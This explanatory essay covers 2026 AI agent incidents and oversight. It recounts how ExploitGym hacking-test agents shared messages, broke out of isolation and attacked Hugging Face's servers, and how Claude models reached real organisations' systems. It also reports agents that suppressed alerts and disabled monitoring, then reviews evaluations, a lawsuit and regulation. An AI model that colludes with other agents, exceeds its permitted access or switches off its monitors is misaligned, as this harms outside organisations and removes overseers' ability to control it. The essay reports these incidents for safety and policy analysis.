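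OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. The instructions ruled out any other approach. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. About 95% of those that joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

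Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private code. According to Hugging Face's statement, quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), they also accessed five customer datasets.

The two accounts differ slightly on what the agents wanted. OpenAI stresses that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject those flags. The second explanation fits better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so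 the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

Many of the agents also had tasks they couldn't complete. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to join the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when it began took part.

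This was therefore overreach, and on a much larger scale than in the commercial deletions. The number of agents probably mattered as much as their skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 20,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

Once one agent shares its method, the others no longer have to find it themselves. Testing agents one at a time would miss this, even if it measured each agent's behaviour accurately.

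The investigation by Wijk and colleagues also has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company to investigate seven questions, none of which covered how well its safeguards worked or how it responded. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made errors and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. The number of agents involved is therefore more certain than their motives, although the evidence for those motives includes reasoning that the agents wrote before they acted.

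### How people noticed

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July, although its staff had seen warning signs for almost two months. The table combines the company's summary with its longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
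|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
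| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and traced the Hugging Face attack the next day |

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI had an alert and a correct explanation of where the activity came from, but no rule requiring someone to stop the run.

OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that models write as they work, but they weren't running on these tests. The company now says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the system it means is August's, which OpenAI had improved using what it learned from the incident. Staff may also receive a warning and let the agents continue, as they did after the June alert.

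In June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under another change, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What people had assumed before the run

OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and it treated the isolation as a reason to run the models without the safeguards in its products. It had to switch off some of those safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. But the test was safe only if the models couldn't hack well enough to get out, and OpenAI was running it to find out how well they could hack. Because OpenAI had relied on the isolation in place of the safeguards, little remained to stop the agents once the isolation failed.

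The set of actions the agents could carry out (G) was larger than the set the evidence supported (E), and OpenAI didn't know it. The company had deliberately given the agents access to a service for installing software but didn't foresee what they could do with it.

Anthropic and an outside evaluator made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It then discovered that it had missed some tests with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth case. A wider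 search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the institute's hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Unlike the people in the four earlier cases, the institute knew what its agent could reach, but it was wrong about how the agent would behave, so checking the permissions would not have been enough.

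Agents can evidently do harm before release. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, what their operators had approved. Twelve occurred in evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, a production database deletion in July 2025, occurred in deployment.

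That doesn't mean deployment is safer, because Bouke included an incident only if the developer, an evaluator or a public authority had published a report on it. AI laboratories investigate their tests and sometimes publish the results, while a company whose agent deletes some records may tell nobody. The audit is better evidence that tests need their own safety checks than that agents behave well in deployment.

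### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". That cost is the part of the loss L in the earlier inequality that falls on outsiders. OpenAI learned from the test, while Hugging Face and its customers bore part of the risk without agreeing to it.

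The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, even an unusually open company has disclosed no more than about a third of its known incidents. Many of the incidents may be trivial, though, and a court hasn't yet tested the claim.

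*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that relies on monitoring to justify an agent's access therefore has to check that the agent can't switch the monitoring off.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The incidents at Anthropic support his claim that other laboratories have the same problem, but a company may still have had a duty to prevent a problem that is common in its industry.

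The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is about what Wijk and colleagues used in computing credits during their six days. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes to its practices, and these demands could matter far more than the penalties.

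### METR's review of Anthropic

Wijk and colleagues investigated after the harm had occurred. An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's case for safety while its models are in use, as METR did with Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Part of that report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Anthropic holds that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. It acknowledges that models may be better at hiding abilities, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

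METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

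The agreement is only partly reassuring, because an argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. METR published its review on 20 October, a little over three months after the date it covers. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it nearly doubled in that time. Task length isn't a direct measure of the ability to cause a catastrophe, but a company can't assume that the July conclusion applies to the models it uses in December.

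Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Readers can therefore trust that this review reflects METR's view, but if a company blocked a review under such terms, they might never learn of it.

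METR had much more private data for its next review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company can't tell from either review whether to give an agent access to its production database, because an agent that poses almost no risk of catastrophe could still delete all of the company's customer records.

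### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Both developers have since given outsiders more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto publication. Other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

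These arrangements should fix some of the problems in the earlier reviews. An evaluator already working inside the organization can ask about a strange alert when it appears, instead of reconstructing it two months later, and can see whether staff follow the rule about pausing a run. The results will depend on what evaluators are allowed to see and whether anyone has to act on their warnings.

Anthropic compares its new evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas the AI evaluators are there because the companies invited them. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, even without meaning to. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their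 drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Embedded evaluators also work at the companies that build the models, but customers usually decide what an agent can access. An evaluator at Anthropic, for example, would not have seen the token that Crane left in a file at PocketOS.

### What the law requires beforehand

No general law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to show that an agent is reliable before giving it the power to delete data or spend money. Other laws may still apply, such as EU data protection law, which requires companies to secure personal data against accidental loss. A company could breach that law if its agent destroys customer records, but the law leaves the company to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

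The EU's AI Act comes closest to a requirement for advance testing. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

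These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. They would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not a coding agent with a key to a car-rental database, because the categories depend mainly on a system's purpose rather than on what its credentials allow it to do. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the required assessment itself.

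The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, so the rules might not have covered it.

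California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some other events also qualify. This may be why the attorney general relied on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance.

An aircraft manufacturer has to persuade a regulator to certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers on it, and needs further approval for significant changes. After a crash in the United States, a federal agency investigates under its own legal authority. It doesn't have to agree its questions with the manufacturer, whereas Wijk and colleagues agreed theirs with OpenAI.

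Certification can still fail. US regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had expanded what MCAS could do during development, but the officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know the full extent of the change. Similarly, an AI agent may have more access than its reviewers considered because it holds a credential that nobody remembers.

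Copying aviation's process for every agent would also be impractical. Certifying a new aircraft type typically takes five to nine years, while developers replace their models every few months. Most agents also do work where mistakes do little harm. A regulator could instead focus on agents that can take irreversible actions, and on the parts of the system that stay the same when the model changes. It might require a company to show that its permission system blocks deletions outside the agent's task, and that the company can restore its data from a backup the agent can't reach.
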